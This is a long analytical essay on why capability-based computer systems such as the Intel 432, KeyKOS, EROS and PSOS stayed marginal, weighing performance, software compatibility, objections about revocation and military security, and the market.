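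Colwell, Edward Gehringer and Jensen published the full analysis in 1988 as *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432*. According to Smotherman's summary, they attributed 25 to 35 percent of lost throughput to the compiler and another 5 to 10 percent to the instruction set. Neither loss was related to capabilities. One fault of the instruction set was that instructions could supply only the constants 0 and 1 directly, which Intel's designers thought "would cover nearly all the need for constants".

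Here are the measured effects together:

| Source of delay | Size | Did protection require it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Unoptimized code from the compiler** | 25–35% of throughput | No |
| **Instruction set** | 5–10% of throughput | No |
| **Waiting for memory** | 25–40% of processor time | Mostly not |
| **Waiting for the instruction decoder** | 3% of processor time | No |
| **Protected context for every call** | Dhrystone would run 20% faster without it | Only for calls between domains |

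These figures overlap, so adding them would count some delays twice. For instance, when the compiler changed environments unnecessarily, it also created extra memory traffic.

The table does not include address lookups. The computer designer Gordon Bell had blamed them for the slowness, but Colwell never saw this effect in his research and said many simulations had shown that the four-entry address cache was large enough.

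His evidence is good for small programs. A program that calculates the Ackermann function, for example, uses so few objects that four cache entries may be enough to keep track of them. But a large program with hundreds of objects could miss the cache much more often, and the simulator handled such programs badly. The study therefore shows that the lookups didn't cause the notorious test results, but not how much they would have slowed the work the 432 was built for.

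### Was object orientation innocent?

Smotherman reports that the 1988 paper still found a slowdown of a factor of two to three from the 432's style of object orientation, even with the mistakes corrected and better hardware added, including data registers, wider buses and an instruction to clear memory. But Colwell said in 1995 that the 432 "wasn't slow because it was object-oriented".

Some arithmetic helps to reconcile the two claims. Suppose a comparable conventional machine does a job in 10 seconds and the 432 takes 100. The ratio of ten is only for illustration, though it lies within the range for the 8086 above. If the compiler and the instruction set together cost 30 to 45 percent of the throughput the machine would otherwise have had, fixing them removes 30 to 45 of those 100 seconds. The hardware additions then have to account for the rest of the improvement:

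| Machine | Time for the job |
|---|---|
| **432 as sold** | 100 seconds |
| **With a better compiler and instruction set** | 55–70 seconds |
| **With the hardware additions as well** | 20–30 seconds |
| **Comparable conventional machine** | 10 seconds |

In this example the 432 wastes 90 seconds. Mistakes and missing hardware account for 70 to 80 of them, and object orientation for the other 10 to 20. So Colwell was right that object orientation did not explain most of the delay. But the improved machine would still take two or three times as long as a conventional one, which is hard to call a minor slowdown.

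Faster calls within a module would reduce the penalty somewhat. If the 20 percent saving on Dhrystone applied generally and the 1988 estimate did not already include it, the factor of two to three would fall to between 1.7 and 2.5.

Capabilities also don't account for all of the slowdown, because the 432 treated even processes and processors as objects. The new instruction for clearing memory suggests that creating objects took noticeable time, since a system has to erase an old object's data before reusing its memory. A machine with simpler or fewer objects could have capabilities without slowing down as much.

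Cantrill's *Revisiting the Intel 432* raises a more serious objection to Colwell's verdict. The 1988 paper, which Cantrill admires, concluded that "artifacts" of the implementation affected performance more than the concepts did. Cantrill thinks the concepts caused many of those artifacts. The circuits for objects took up room on the chip, which left less for registers and caches. The hardware also depended on the compiler to choose protected contexts sensibly, so it could not be fast without an unusually good compiler, which Intel had not written.

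This objection is at least partly right. *Resurrecting the Intel iAPX-432 32-bit microprocessor* (Smith, 2015) also agrees with Colwell on the main question, but notes that some of the hardware choices were forced by the size of chips that factories could make in the late 1970s. It attributes others to inadequate or flawed analysis. The lack of constants probably belongs in the second group, while a large data cache would have been difficult to fit next to the object circuits. Colwell said he had no evidence that lack of space was the reason for the small address cache. In 1981, then, hardware protection could slow a processor down by taking up chip space that could have been used to make it faster, though this slowdown would shrink as chips got bigger.

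Putting functions in hardware also had some benefits. Colwell and his colleagues cite work by George Cox and others showing that the 432's built-in message passing was much faster than an equivalent written in software. The small test programs didn't send messages, so the results didn't show this advantage.

### A 432 without the compiler

In 1982 the 8086 was several times faster than the 432. In 2026 a hobbyist called MarkTheQuasiEngineer tested whether the compiler explained the gap. He built a small computer around the 432's two-chip General Data Processor and wrote a program to calculate 2,048 digits of pi. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* reports that an 8086 running the same algorithm took 2.5 times as long.

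He wrote the program in the processor's own instructions, without Intel's compiler. He concluded that the 432's reputation had more to do with poor compiler optimization than with the basic design. The result also shows that checking memory references need not slow a program severely, because programmers could not turn off the 432's checks.

But the test avoids nearly everything else that protection might slow down. Its author explained in the comments that the whole program ran in a single context, so it never made the slow calls. He also used the simplest form of addressing and kept values in the one place on the chip that worked like a register. In a forum thread about the article, David Chisnall suspected that a pi test was "quite misleading". Such a test is almost entirely arithmetic and does no memory management.

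The article doesn't give the clock speeds of the two processors either, so part of the 432's lead may come from a faster clock. Its results are good evidence that the 432 could do arithmetic at a respectable speed for its time, but much weaker evidence of how fast it ran large programs divided into many protected modules, which is what the machine was sold to run.

### EROS against Linux

EROS ran on ordinary Pentium-class processors, which already had registers and caches, and used their page tables for the frequent memory checks.

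Shapiro, Smith and Farber measured the speed of the rest of the system with microbenchmarks, each of which times one basic operation on its own. They compared operations in EROS with similar ones in Linux. The speeds were generally comparable, including for communication between processes, which a capability system uses constantly. The researchers called this surprising, since people expected both capabilities and persistence to be slow.

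EROS achieved this although speed was not its designers' main concern. In slides for the same 1999 conference, Shapiro, Smith and Farber ranked performance last of their five priorities, after security, availability, fault tolerance and ease of change. The kernel also kept checking its own data for inconsistencies, so that it would never save a corrupted state in a checkpoint. They compared this to running a kernel permanently compiled for debugging. By 2004 Shapiro was more confident. In the abstract of a talk, Shapiro (2004), in *Lessons from the EROS Experiment*, called EROS and L4 the two fastest microkernels in the world. (A microkernel is a small kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs.)

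The designers ran these tests on their own system. More importantly, a microbenchmark measures how long one operation takes, while a user's waiting time also depends on how many operations a program needs. Suppose a microbenchmark shows that sending a message takes 2 microseconds on both Linux and EROS. On Linux, a program might use a library routine that runs in the same process and needs no message. On EROS, a careful designer might put that routine in a separate domain. Each use would then take a message and a reply, or 4 microseconds, and 100,000 uses would add 0.4 seconds.

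Comparing whole applications could have shown how much this matters, but EROS had few to compare. In a June 1999 mailing list message, Shapiro (1999) called the system "quite fast" but said it had minimal applications and still needed a working TCP/IP stack, the software a computer uses to communicate over the internet. Nobody could yet test whether a busy web server served more pages on EROS or on Linux.

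### Which costs were unavoidable

Checks on individual memory references take little time when the hardware makes them. The pi program ran quickly with them, and EROS used checks that ordinary processors were already making for other reasons. Lookups need not be slow either, if the system can save and reuse the result. Plessey's capability registers, the CAP's capability unit and the page tables in EROS all did this. It remains uncertain how well the 432's small cache would have worked with large programs.

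Every domain switch takes time, since some part of the system has to change what the running code may use. Designers can make each switch faster, as EROS did, or have fewer of them. One commenter on the Hackaday article, who says he worked at Intel while it was developing the 432, expected the machine to fail because switching between domains would take too long. He says he had succeeded earlier with a transaction-processing system at Honeywell, on a processor that also had protected domains, because he chose the boundaries himself and could control how often the program crossed them. His account is unverified, but having fewer boundaries does make a program faster, while giving each part of it more authority than it needs. The builders of the CAP made the same compromise when they combined small segments.

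Protecting very small objects adds a lot of overhead for similar reasons, and EROS avoided some of it by protecting whole pages. Its speed therefore doesn't prove that a system could protect every small table or list with as little overhead.

Another capability machine need not have had the 432's compiler, its narrow connection to memory or its lack of constants. Intel corrected some of its mistakes in Release 3.0, which prepared contexts in advance. Smith thinks this release achieved about as much as was possible without redesigning the hardware, but calls it "too little too late". The larger repairs were only simulated, and the paper that listed them appeared in 1988, three years after the date Smotherman gives for the end of the 432.

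Slowness is therefore a good explanation for the failure of the 432, whose buyers could see the difference within minutes. EROS was about as fast as Linux on basic operations but lacked programs to run in 1999, so slowness is a poor explanation for why it stayed marginal.

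## Compatibility with existing software

EROS lacked programs, and its designers couldn't simply copy over the many that ran on Unix. Ordinary programs depend on C's conventions for treating memory and Unix's conventions for giving programs access to files, and both conflict with capabilities.

### Pointers in C

Unix and most of its programs are written in C. A C program refers to a place in memory through a pointer, which on most machines is just a numeric address. Programmers have taken advantage of this in many ways.

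Suppose each record in an address book contains a phone number and a pointer to the next record. On the Plessey and Cambridge machines, data and capabilities had to be in separate segments, so a compiler that turned pointers into capabilities would have to split every record in two. A program that copied a record as a plain run of bytes, which is common in C, would then copy only the data half. Tagged memory allows the phone number and pointer to stay together, but if the record were copied through ordinary data registers, the copied pointer would lose its tag and be useless.

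Some programs also do arithmetic on pointers. If every record starts at an address divisible by 8, the last three bits of its address are always 0, and a programmer can store other information in them. The program might store 40,001 to mean "the record at 40,000, already printed", and subtract the 1 before using the pointer. On a capability machine, the result of this arithmetic is an ordinary number, and the hardware does not accept it as a reference, because otherwise programs could forge capabilities. Miller and Shapiro exclude C++, a descendant of C, from their model of capability programming because it lets programs convert integers into pointers.

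The C standard doesn't guarantee that such tricks work on every machine, and careful programmers can avoid them. But programmers who had only used machines with one flat range of addresses had little reason to avoid them.

A compiler can avoid these problems by putting all of a program's data in one large segment and treating each pointer as a position within it. Old programs then work, but the hardware checks only that each access stays inside the segment, so a program that writes past the end of one array can still overwrite the next. The segment also has to be large enough to hold all the data. On the Intel 432, the data part of an object could hold at most 64K bytes, so an array of 20,000 four-byte numbers would not fit.

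KeyKOS and EROS avoided the conflict similarly. Each domain had an ordinary address space in which C pointers worked as usual, and its keys were kept outside that space. C was therefore an obstacle mainly for machines that used capabilities for every memory reference. KeyKOS and EROS had to deal only with operating system conventions, but they gave up protection between the parts of a single program.

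### What Unix programs expect

Unix programmers assume that all files are in one directory tree, that a program can open any of them by name at any time, and that it runs with the permissions of the user who started it.

When a Unix program starts another, it normally calls "fork", which copies the running process, including its memory, user identity and open files. The copy then usually calls "exec", which replaces its program with a different one but keeps the user identity and any open files that the programmer hasn't arranged to close. A new program therefore gets all of its parent's access by default, whereas in KeyKOS it gets only the keys that its creator chooses to install.

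Some programs need more authority than the user who runs them. An ordinary user can't write to the system's password file, for example, but must be able to change his own password. Unix solves this with "setuid", a mark on a program file that makes the program run as the file's owner. The password program runs as the administrator, checks which user started it, and changes only that user's entry. While it runs, it could also change anything else on the machine.

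A capability system has no user identity for a program to switch. Instead, a domain that holds a key to the password file can change passwords for users. It can give each user a different key for sending it requests, so that it knows whose entry to change. This is safer, but the old password program can't run this way without changes, because it relies on the system to identify the user.

### Copying a file in two ways

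Miller and Shapiro use two Unix commands to show how much depends on the way a program receives its files. Both copy the contents of foo.txt into bar.txt:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

With the first command, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) passes two file names to cp as text, and cp asks the system to open those files. Since the user might type any names, the least authority cp can work with is all of the user's authority over files.

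With the second command, the shell opens foo.txt for reading and bar.txt for writing before cat starts. It then gives cat the two open file descriptors, but not the file names. The cat program copies from one descriptor to the other, so it needs access to only those two descriptors.

In both cases the user chooses the files by typing their names, but a different program resolves the names. In the second case the shell does, so it still needs access to everything the user owns, as the command interpreter in KeyKOS does.

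On Unix, the second command is no safer than the first, because cat still runs with all the user's authority. File descriptors are already close to capabilities, so the bigger change, as Miller and Shapiro point out, is to stop programs from opening files by name.

That change affects the shell first. The shell has to determine which words in a command are file names, and whether the program will read or write each file. The symbols < and > indicate both, but nothing in the first command does, so "foo.txt" could be a word to search for. Either users have to learn a new notation or every program has to come with a description of its arguments.

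The programs have to change too. A new version of cp, the Unix copy program, would accept references to two open files instead of opening the files itself. This loses a few conveniences. For example, the Unix word-counting program wc prints a file's name next to the count if it opened the file itself, but it can't if the shell opened the file.

Rewriting cp would take an afternoon, but rewriting a compiler is harder. A source file can include other files by name, and those can include more, so the shell can't open them all in advance. The user would have to pass the compiler a capability for reading a whole directory, much as Dennis and Van Horn proposed, and the compiler would have to look up names in that directory instead of in the shared tree. Many programs also open fonts, settings and temporary files that the user doesn't know about. Whoever installs such a program has to identify these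 files and supply them.

### Running other systems on KeyKOS

KeyKOS's builders had to deal with compatibility early because Tymshare's customers already had software, so they made KeyKOS imitate other operating systems. Bomberger and colleagues list five: Unix, IBM's VM/370, part of IBM's large mainframe system MVS, EDX, and RPS. VM users mostly worked in CMS, a simple single-user system, and in the mid-1980s KeyKOS's own programmers did most of their development in CMS running on KeyKOS.

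The imitation depends on the domain keeper, a program that the kernel calls when another program tries something the kernel doesn't handle. In KeyNIX, the Unix layer that Key Logic began in July 1990, a program opens a file as follows:

1. The program executes the usual Unix instruction for a system call, with the file's name.
2. The kernel stops the program and sends a message to its keeper, called the Unix Keeper. The message contains the program's registers and a key for restarting it.
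3. The Unix Keeper sends the name to the domain that represents the root of the file tree. That domain passes the request on to others until one returns a key to the segment that contains the file's data.
4. The Unix Keeper adds the file to its table of open files.
5. It restarts the program, which receives an ordinary file descriptor and never sees a key.

Every Unix process has its own copy of the Unix Keeper, so a crash in one copy affects only that process. The copies share the tables of processes and open files.

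One developer built KeyNIX in six months without looking at the Unix source code, though he used parts of an earlier version for System/370. It took about 16,000 lines of C. The machine was an Omron Luna/88K workstation, which normally ran a version of Berkeley Unix based on the Mach 2.5 kernel. Compilers, shells and the X Window System ran on KeyNIX without changes to their program files. Programs compiled for Mach 2.5 needed new start-up code and a few new library routines, but no recompiling.

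KeyNIX had no networking. The developer implemented only the system calls that the chosen programs needed, and faked some of those. The call that reports a program's resource use always returned the same numbers. The Unix command that lists running processes reads the kernel's memory directly, so KeyNIX supplied fake contents just good enough for that command.

Signals caused the most trouble. A Unix process can receive a signal at any moment, for instance when the user presses a key to interrupt it, but a KeyKOS domain handles one message at a time. To keep the Unix Keeper free to receive signals, the developer put extra domains in front of slow devices and at both ends of every pipe (a channel that carries data from one program to another).

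Bomberger and colleagues compared KeyNIX with Mach 2.5 on the same kind of workstation:

| Operation | KeyNIX | Mach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask for the process's own number** | 12,000 per second | 30,000 per second |
| **Open and close a file** | 714 per second | 2,777 per second |
| **Create a process with fork, then end it** | 64 per second | 10 per second |
| **Load a new program with exec** | 151 per second | 12 per second |
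| **Add and remove a page of memory** | 2,564 per second | 181 per second |
| **Send data through a pipe and back** | 0.59 megabytes per second | 1.05 megabytes per second |
| **Write and read a one-megabyte file ten times** | 4 seconds | 26 seconds |

KeyNIX was slow when a small request had to pass through several domains. To open a file, the system looked up each part of the file's path in turn. The developer had made every file and directory a separate domain to see how far he could take the idea, and this added four domain switches to each step of the lookup. Bomberger and colleagues concluded that this design was a mistake and proposed putting the whole file system into one domain. That would be faster, but a bug in it could then damage every file.

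The disk result slightly overstates KeyNIX's speed, because KeyKOS delays disk writes until the next checkpoint. But the test still took only 4.4 seconds when the testers forced a checkpoint during it.

The company that sold KeyKOS made these measurements on a prototype, and its engineers called the comparison limited. They reported that someone editing text and running commands in windows would notice no significant difference in speed. Hardy claimed that KeyKOS consistently matched or beat the original systems, but the published timings cover only Unix. Even allowing for some enthusiasm from the vendor, these timings suggest that a capability system could run Unix programs at a usable speed.

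### The emulation dilemma

Unix programs did not gain least authority on KeyNIX. Every copy of the Unix Keeper must hold a key to the root of the file tree, because any program might request any file by name. If the Keeper rejected names that Unix would accept, the programs would stop working. It can therefore apply only the rules of Unix, so a card game can read its user's mail. Likewise, a perfect imitation of Tymshare's old operating system would have let the compiler overwrite the billing file again.

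Emulation still let customers' programs survive power failures, and two customers who distrusted each other could each have an emulated system with no keys to the other's. But IBM's VM already gave each user a separate virtual machine. The features that only a capability system offered, such as the factory for secret programs and secret data, required software that used keys directly, and there was little of it.

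The alternative is to offer only the strict interface and wait for people to write programs for it. EROS came closer to this, and it had few applications. A system can also offer both interfaces, as KeyKOS did. But then software companies can sell the Unix version of a program to everyone and have no pressing reason to write one for the strict interface.

One compromise is to give each old program a small emulated system of its own. The card game could still open any file in its system, but the only files there would be the game and its saved scores. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) recommends restricting old programs in this way and replacing them one at a time. It acknowledges that this doesn't limit access within a program. If Excel is given access to one spreadsheet, every routine in Excel could overwrite it, even the one that calculates square roots.

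This works well for a card game but is more awkward for a word processor, because the user wants to open a different document every few minutes and somebody has to give the program access to each one.

### Authority from the user's choice of file

Capability designers replied that users already show which file a program needs, and when, by double-clicking on a document or picking it in a dialog box. The system can treat that choice as permission, without a separate prompt.

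Letting users grant a program access to a file by picking it in a dialog box is safe only if the program doesn't control the dialog box. In CapDesk, an experimental desktop written in the capability language E, a trusted component called the powerbox has access to all the user's files. When a program wants to open a document, the powerbox displays the list of files. The user picks one, and the powerbox gives the program access to that file alone, much as a Unix shell opens a file and passes it to `cat` in the command `cat < file`.

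Miller and colleagues contrast this with sandboxes that use a fixed list of permissions. Whoever writes the list can't know which documents the user will later want to edit, so it either omits some the user needs or grants more access than is safe. A sandbox that asks about each new permission soon overwhelms the user with warnings.

CapDesk's protection covered only programs written for it in E. Hewlett-Packard's Polaris applied the same idea to unmodified programs on Windows XP. It ran each program in a separate Windows account with almost no permissions. When the user double-clicked on a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it to a folder that this account could use, started Excel there, and kept the copy and the original in sync. If the user chose "Open" inside Excel, Polaris replaced Excel's dialog box with its own. A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet, but the account had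 no permission to read or change the user's other documents. Polaris used ordinary access control lists to get some of the effect of capabilities.

The evidence that people could work this way is encouraging but thin. From June 2005, about 25 people at Hewlett-Packard and some outsiders used an early version. Its developers reported that most of them hardly noticed it, and that one executive worked for several days before anyone told him it was on his machine. They also said it had protected several users from viruses. But the developers were reporting on their own work, mostly as used by colleagues, and had no comparison group.

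*Aligning usability and security* (2006), a usability study of the same early version, is less favorable. Participants still had problems, especially when they had to make security decisions, and some knowingly gave up protection to finish their work faster. Polaris made that easy, because users could always start a program normally, with all their permissions. The designers had hoped to leave users almost no security decisions, and the study shows that Polaris had not yet achieved this. It doesn't refute the idea, since an alpha release is bound to have flaws.

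Some programs, including many games and the encryption program PGP, didn't work under Polaris, and spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets worked badly. Polaris also didn't restrict network access, so a virus could still send the open document to a stranger.

Other programs need more access than a user can grant by choosing a file. A backup program has to read everything while the user is away. Miller and colleagues consider an email program the worst case among those ordinary people use, because it needs the address book, the encryption keys and the network at once. They would grant some of these permissions at installation and then divide them among the program's parts, so that the encryption library, for example, couldn't read the address book. But the email program would have to be written for this purpose.

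## Objections in principle and the government's security criteria

Some critics thought capabilities would be the wrong way to control access even on a fast machine with plenty of software. They argued that because any program can pass on a capability, an owner can't take access back or find out who has it, and secrets can leak. By 1986 these objections were common enough that Rajunas and colleagues answered each one in their paper on KeyKOS.

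### Taking access back

The owner of an object can't search through other people's programs and remove their copies of a capability. Miller and colleagues report that as late as 2001, Chander, Dean and Mitchell called revocation "infeasible" in systems where capabilities are unforgeable references.

The standard reply is to lend access through an intermediate object that the owner can switch off. Suppose a firm wants an outside accountant's program to read its ledger until Friday:

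1. The firm's program has a direct capability for the ledger. It creates a forwarder with two parts, one that passes requests on to the ledger and one that works as a switch.
2. It gives the accountant's program a capability for the forwarding part and keeps the capability for the switch.
3. The accountant's program reads the ledger through the forwarder. It also gives a copy of its capability to a tax adviser's program.
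4. On Friday the firm turns off the switch, and the forwarder drops its capability for the ledger. The accountant and the tax adviser still have their capabilities, but these now lead to an object that does nothing.

Nobody can recall the capability itself, as the critics said, but the owner can make it and every copy useless without knowing where the copies went. Redell described this method in 1974, and Herbert's revoker for the CAP-3 was a version of it.

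The extra object slows each request. If the forwarder is a separate domain on KeyKOS, each request needs one more domain switch, which takes about 200 instructions. Karger (1988), in *Improving security and performance for capability systems*, suggested that hardware could cache where a chain of intermediate objects led and skip the chain the next time. Miller and colleagues say that KeyKOS and EROS both use this kind of shortcut.

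A bigger drawback is that the owner has to plan ahead. If the firm gives the accountant a direct capability, it can later end his access only by destroying the ledger. If it gives the accountant and its bank the same forwarder, it can't cut off one without the other. Replies also need care. If the ledger answers a request with a direct capability for a scanned invoice, the accountant's program can still read the invoice after Friday, because that capability doesn't go through the forwarder. Rajunas and colleagues thought that adding another intermediate object to monitor what the two sides exchanged would solve this in some cases.

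A file's owner can remove any name from its access control list at any time, without advance preparation. But a Unix program that already has the file open can keep reading it. Neither access control lists nor capabilities can take back information that someone has already copied.

### Finding out who has access

A capability system has no single list of the people who can use a file. To find out who can read it, an administrator has to search every C-list, follow every forwarder, and work out which person each program serves. This mattered to the US Defense Department, whose policy required records of who could see which data.

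Rajunas and colleagues proposed a "security administrator", a program with a database of current and past connections between objects and the times they changed. In 1986 they had a prototype of the database but had not yet written the program. Searching every capability was feasible, since Plessey's garbage collector already examined all of them in memory and on disk.

Capability designers could fairly answer that an administrator learns less from a file's access list than it seems. The list doesn't show who might get a copy from someone on it, or which of that person's programs might send the file to a stranger. Still, an administrator can print the list and check it against the staff directory, and KeyKOS had nothing as convenient. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller and colleagues, doesn't address this objection, which seems never to have been fully answered.

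### Boebert's argument

Armed forces want a stronger guarantee than an owner's ability to choose who reads a file. Documents have classifications, such as "secret", people have clearances, and no user should be able to override the rules that connect them. Computer systems usually express these rules as two properties:

- **Simple Security Property:** a program can read only what is classified at or below its own level.
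- **\*-Property** (pronounced "star property"): a program can write only to places classified at or above its own level.

The \*-Property exists because a trustworthy officer may run an untrustworthy program. Without the property, the program could read a secret file and copy its contents into an unclassified one.

Earl Boebert of Honeywell argued in September 1984 that an "unmodified" capability machine cannot enforce the \*-Property. By "unmodified" he meant a machine in which capabilities alone control access to storage, and each capability consists of a reference and an access mode such as read or write. His three-page paper is in the proceedings of the *7th DoD/NBS Computer Security Conference*, held in Gaithersburg, Maryland.

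Miller and colleagues, who reject his conclusion, describe the scenario with two levels. Alice's program and a segment called Low are at the lower level, and Bob's program and a segment called High are at the upper one. A trusted "oracle" knows everyone's level and hands out exactly the capabilities that the two properties allow:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's program** | read, write | write |
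| **Bob's program** | read | read, write |

The leak then takes four steps:

1. Alice's program takes its capability for writing to Low and stores a copy of it in Low.
2. Bob's program reads Low, as it is entitled to do, and finds the capability there.
3. Bob's program reads a secret from High and uses the capability to write the secret into Low.
4. Alice's program reads the secret.

The oracle never made a mistake. It refused to give Bob's program a capability for writing to Low, but Alice's program supplied one anyway.

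The attack depends on step 1, where a program that can write data into a segment can also write a capability there, and on step 2, where a program that can read the data can also pick up the capability. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems treat these as different operations. The oracle can then hand out separate rights for data and for capabilities, and refuse any right that would let capabilities cross between levels:

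| | Data in Low | Capabilities in Low | Data in High | Capabilities in High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's program** | read, write | read, write | write | none |
| **Bob's program** | read | none | read, write | read, write |

Alice's program can still store its capability in Low, but Bob's program can't load it from there. Alice's program can't store it in High either, so Bob's program has no way to write to Low. Miller and colleagues argue that this system still counts as unmodified under Boebert's definition, and they cite a formal proof that separate controls on data and capabilities are enough.

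Boebert's argument holds for a machine on which the right to move data includes the right to move capabilities. It also applies to "password capability" systems such as Amoeba, where a capability is a long number that is hard to guess. Any program that can send a number can send such a capability, although some later designs avoided this problem. But Boebert didn't show that capability systems in general must leak. The design of Plessey's machine, published twelve years before his paper, already had separate rights for data and capabilities.

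With this repair, Bob's program can no longer accept any capability from the lower level, even a harmless one for reading a new file, and has to request it from the oracle instead. The oracle also needs the level of every program and segment. So the system still needs something like labels, even if the kernel doesn't check them each time a program reads or writes.

In a 2015 mailing list discussion, Jerry Leichter praised the paper by Miller and colleagues but said it "cheats a bit", because it answers complaints about capabilities by extending the model. This is unfair on revocation and Boebert's scenario, since both replies rely on designs from the early 1970s. Peter Gutmann objected in the same discussion that Miller and colleagues could "demolish" almost any criticism with well-chosen examples and solutions that need not work in practice. His objection is stronger, because although KeyKOS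 used its factories every day, Rajunas and colleagues described it only as a suitable base for military rules, and some necessary parts did not exist yet.

### What the government asked for

While researchers argued about capabilities, the Defense Department was deciding how to rate the security of commercial systems. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria became known as the Orange Book because of its orange cover. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls working on successive drafts, from a powder-blue one in May 1982 to the orange one of August 1983.

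Schaefer's experience went back to ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War. It gave each new file the highest classification of any file the user had opened in that session, and an access list limited to people who could read all of those files. After a while the list often contained only one person. Users found this maddening, and sometimes couldn't reopen a file they had just closed. So at least one of the people behind the criteria knew labels and access lists well, including their faults.

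The criteria have seven classes, from D for systems that fail to A1 at the top. Several requirements were easier to meet on a system with user accounts and access lists than on KeyKOS:

| Starts at class | Requirement | Accounts and access lists | KeyKOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | Control which named users can use which named objects | The lists do this already | Programs hold the keys, and the kernel doesn't know about users |
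| **C2** | Record which user did what | Every process carries a user's identity | The kernel doesn't identify callers, so a service has to give each user a different key |
| **C2** | Let only authorized users give others access | The owner edits the list | Any program can pass on its keys, unless its compartment prevents this |
| **B1** | Put a sensitivity label on every process and file, and apply the rules for reading and writing | Designers add a label to each | The kernel has no labels |

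The criteria did not forbid capabilities, and at the lower classes they mentioned access control lists only as an example. Rajunas and colleagues thought KeyKOS could satisfy the Defense Department's policy without labels inside the system. They argued that labels matter when a program can name a file it has no right to use, because the system then needs some basis for refusing access. A KeyKOS program can't name such a file, so they focused instead on which programs can communicate. A trusted program could still print the right classification on any output.

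They also rejected the popular compromise of adding a security label to every capability and checking it on each use. They thought this would slow the system down and put policy into the kernel, which was supposed to provide only mechanisms. Their reasoning is sound, but an evaluator applying the class B1 criteria would have looked for labels on processes and files and found none.

Makers of conventional systems could add the features they lacked. The government's National Computer Security Center joined AT&T Bell Laboratories and others in a working group on access control lists for Unix, which tried to satisfy the criteria without breaking existing applications. A system with labels could also earn the top rating, class A1. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1* records that a Honeywell machine did so with mandatory labels, controls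 based on users' need to know, and extensive auditing.

These ratings affected purchases. The Defense Department required a risk assessment for its systems, which set a minimum class based on the sensitivity of the data and the users' clearances. A capability system without a rating would have been hard to sell for such work, however good its protection was.

### PSOS

The government had also paid for a capability design, the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), which began in 1973 at SRI International, a research institute in California. Two of its designers, Neumann and Feiertag, looked back on it in *PSOS Revisited* (2003).

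PSOS has seventeen layers, and each uses only its own services and those of the layers below. Capabilities are the bottom layer, and the designers meant to build the bottom seven layers in hardware. PSOS uses tagged memory, and only two instructions produce capabilities. One creates a capability with a new identifier and all rights, and the other copies an existing capability with the same rights or fewer.

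The designers wrote a precise mathematical specification for each layer, so that someone could prove that the design was secure and then that the code matched the design. They carried out only a few simple proofs, as illustrations.

PSOS could also stop capabilities from spreading by marking a segment so that it accepted only capabilities with a particular right, called a "store permission". In Boebert's scenario, the oracle could mark Low this way and leave the permission out of the capability that Alice's program holds for writing to Low. The hardware would then block step 1. SRI published this design in 1980, four years before Boebert's paper. Neumann and Feiertag add that programmers could enforce military classifications either in the capability mechanism or in an application on top of it.

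SRI finished the design in 1980 and continued related research until 1983, but PSOS never became a working product. The National Security Agency paid Ford Aerospace and Honeywell to study whether they could build it. Ford Aerospace used the specification method for a different secure system, KSOS. Honeywell and a company that grew out of it later developed the Secure Ada Target, the LOCK system and the Sidewinder firewall, which adopted PSOS's strict typing of objects.

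The Secure Ada Target also pursued the idea of building military classifications into the capability mechanism, and Boebert co-wrote a paper on this work. So he doesn't seem to have wanted designers to abandon capabilities, and his own paper reads more naturally as a case for modifying them, as his employer was doing.

Neumann and Feiertag report that Defense Department researchers in the 1980s preferred small kernels that enforced classifications, surrounded by other trusted code for everything the kernels couldn't do. The kernels tended to grow, and the trusted code became bloated once it had to support general-purpose applications. Neumann and Feiertag also blame the pull of mainstream products and weak demand for security. They don't mention revocation or Boebert's argument among the reasons capabilities stayed marginal, and they suspect the reasons had little to do with technical merit.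 As designers of PSOS they had some motive to think so, but they also knew the government's research programs from the inside.

### Did the objections reach buyers?

The objections influenced researchers. Miller and colleagues trace Boebert's influence through Karger, who wrote in his 1988 thesis that capability systems had a "fundamental inability" to solve the confinement problem. Eight pages later, Karger explained how KeyKOS solved it. Li Gong cited Boebert in 1989 when he proposed a capability system with extra identity checks. An influential 1997 paper on Java security called the free sharing of capabilities a fundamental flaw.

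Miller and colleagues also say that people cited these beliefs as reasons to avoid capabilities, but their examples come from research papers. They don't name a customer who turned down a capability system because of revocation, audit or the \*-Property. Some customers plausibly did, particularly in government, but that is conjecture.

The dates limit how much the objections can explain. Intel's 432 had already done badly in the Berkeley speed comparison of June 1982, a month after the first draft of the criteria and two years before Boebert's paper. The System 250 and the CAP were older still. KeyKOS is the system the objections most likely hurt, because Key Logic was trying to sell it from 1985, when the criteria were new and Boebert's argument was circulating. But a company choosing a computer to run its payroll would hardly have considered military classifications.

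## Buyers, vendors and established platforms

Around 1980, a company buying a computer for its payroll would compare prices, speed and available programs. Most capability systems did badly in such comparisons, but IBM sold thousands of one capability machine, the System/38, to this kind of customer.

### Intel's stopgap

Intel meant the 432 to be its main processor for the 1980s. According to *Birth of a Standard*, executives saw the 8086 as a minor stopgap when work on it began in May 1976, and put their hopes in the 8800, the project that became the 432. Dave House of Intel agrees in the Computer History Museum's *Intel Crush Oral History Panel* (2014) that the 8800 was the "official next generation product".

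In ABC News' *Stephen Morse*, the engineer who designed the 8086 recalls that management gave him very few requirements, one of which was to make it somehow compatible with the 8080, Intel's successful 8-bit processor. The 8086 couldn't run existing 8080 programs unchanged, but it was familiar to Intel's customers.

The 8800, later named the iAPX 432, was much more ambitious. Its manager, Bill Lattin, told Intel's president, Gordon Moore, that the design was extremely complex and that he couldn't judge how good it was. The Chip Letter's *iAPX432* recounts that Moore reassured him, believing the processor would finally get Intel into the computer business. In 1979 Intel chose Ada as the main language for the 432. Ada had the Defense Department's backing, and *The complex history of the Intel i960 RISC processor* (2023) notes that its supporters expected it to dominate the 1980s.

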